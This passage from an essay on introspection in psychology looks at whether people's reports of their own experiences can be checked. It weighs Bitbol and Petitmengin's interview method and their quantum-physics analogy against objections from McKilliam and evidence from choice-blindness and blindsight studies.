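The beeper alone can't test the third step either, because participants report their state before the interruption. But a researcher could also record their pulse continuously, and ask half of them how nervous they were just before the beep and the other half how nervous they are now. If both groups are good at introspection and the beep startles them, the answers about "before" should follow the earlier pulse and the answers about "now" should follow the later one. If both sets of answers follow the later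 pulse, people are reporting the altered state as the prior one. If neither set follows the pulse, either the reports are faulty or pulse is a poor measure of nervousness, and the researcher would need another measure to tell which.

### Judging reports without an untouched original

Bitbol and Petitmengin think that searching for the undisturbed state is a mistake. Their model is quantum physics, where Niels Bohr came to reject physicists' early description of a measuring device as disturbing the particle it measures, since nobody could find out even in principle what the particle had been like apart from any measurement. He said instead that the particle and the device together define what physicists observe. Bitbol and Petitmengin say much the same about experience. Even the person herself can't check her report against the original experience, because comparing them is a new experience,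 and the old one becomes part of it.

Instead of checking a report against the original experience, they judge it by its coherence, including its coherence with brain measurements, and by how the person produced it. An interviewer looks for postures and speech rhythms that suggest the person is in touch with the experience as she describes it. The interviewer also asks her *how* the experience went and steers her away from explaining her reasons. That seems wise, since listing reasons changed people's taste in posters.

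This approach makes most sense where there is nothing else to measure. In the early 1900s, Titchener's laboratory at Cornell reported that all thought involves images or sensations, while a group in Würzburg reported thoughts without any. John B. Watson treated the disagreement as a reason to give up introspection. Bitbol and Petitmengin cite a later rereading of the reports, which found that the two laboratories had interpreted much the same descriptions differently. People in both had described vague, fleeting processes that seemed to carry a whole meaning at once.

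But reports can be consistent and still be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson's participants and the outside observers gave the same mistaken explanations. Bitbol and Petitmengin acknowledge that shared prejudice can produce agreement, which is partly why they also rely on signs that an interviewer notices. Those signs may not be enough, since people in the choice-blindness experiment sounded much the same whether or not they had made the choice they were explaining. But the raters there weren't trained interviewers looking for those signs.

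Checking reports against the brain and behaviour has a different weakness. McKilliam points out that it gives researchers a reason to trust a report when everything agrees, but no guidance when it doesn't. For example, people with blindsight, which results from damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision, say they can't see objects that they can locate and sometimes identify. Some researchers conclude that these people perceive the objects unconsciously. Others think they have poor but conscious vision and fail to acknowledge it. Looking for agreement can't show which of the conflicting evidence to reject.

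The comparison with quantum physics may also be wrong. Bohr's move was reasonable because physicists had no other way to study the particle. An electrician does have another way to study the circuit, and the tests of mental imagery suggest that psychologists are beginning to have one for some experiences. Bitbol and Petitmengin could reply that the pupil of an eye isn't an experience. McKilliam would answer that a column of mercury isn't a feeling of warmth either, but people still learned to use it to correct their feelings.

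Bitbol and Petitmengin's evidence for their interview method also depends on having an original to check reports against. They write that the interview raised the match between people's choice of a face and their later report of it from about 30% to about 80%. The researchers could calculate those figures only because they already knew which face each person had chosen.
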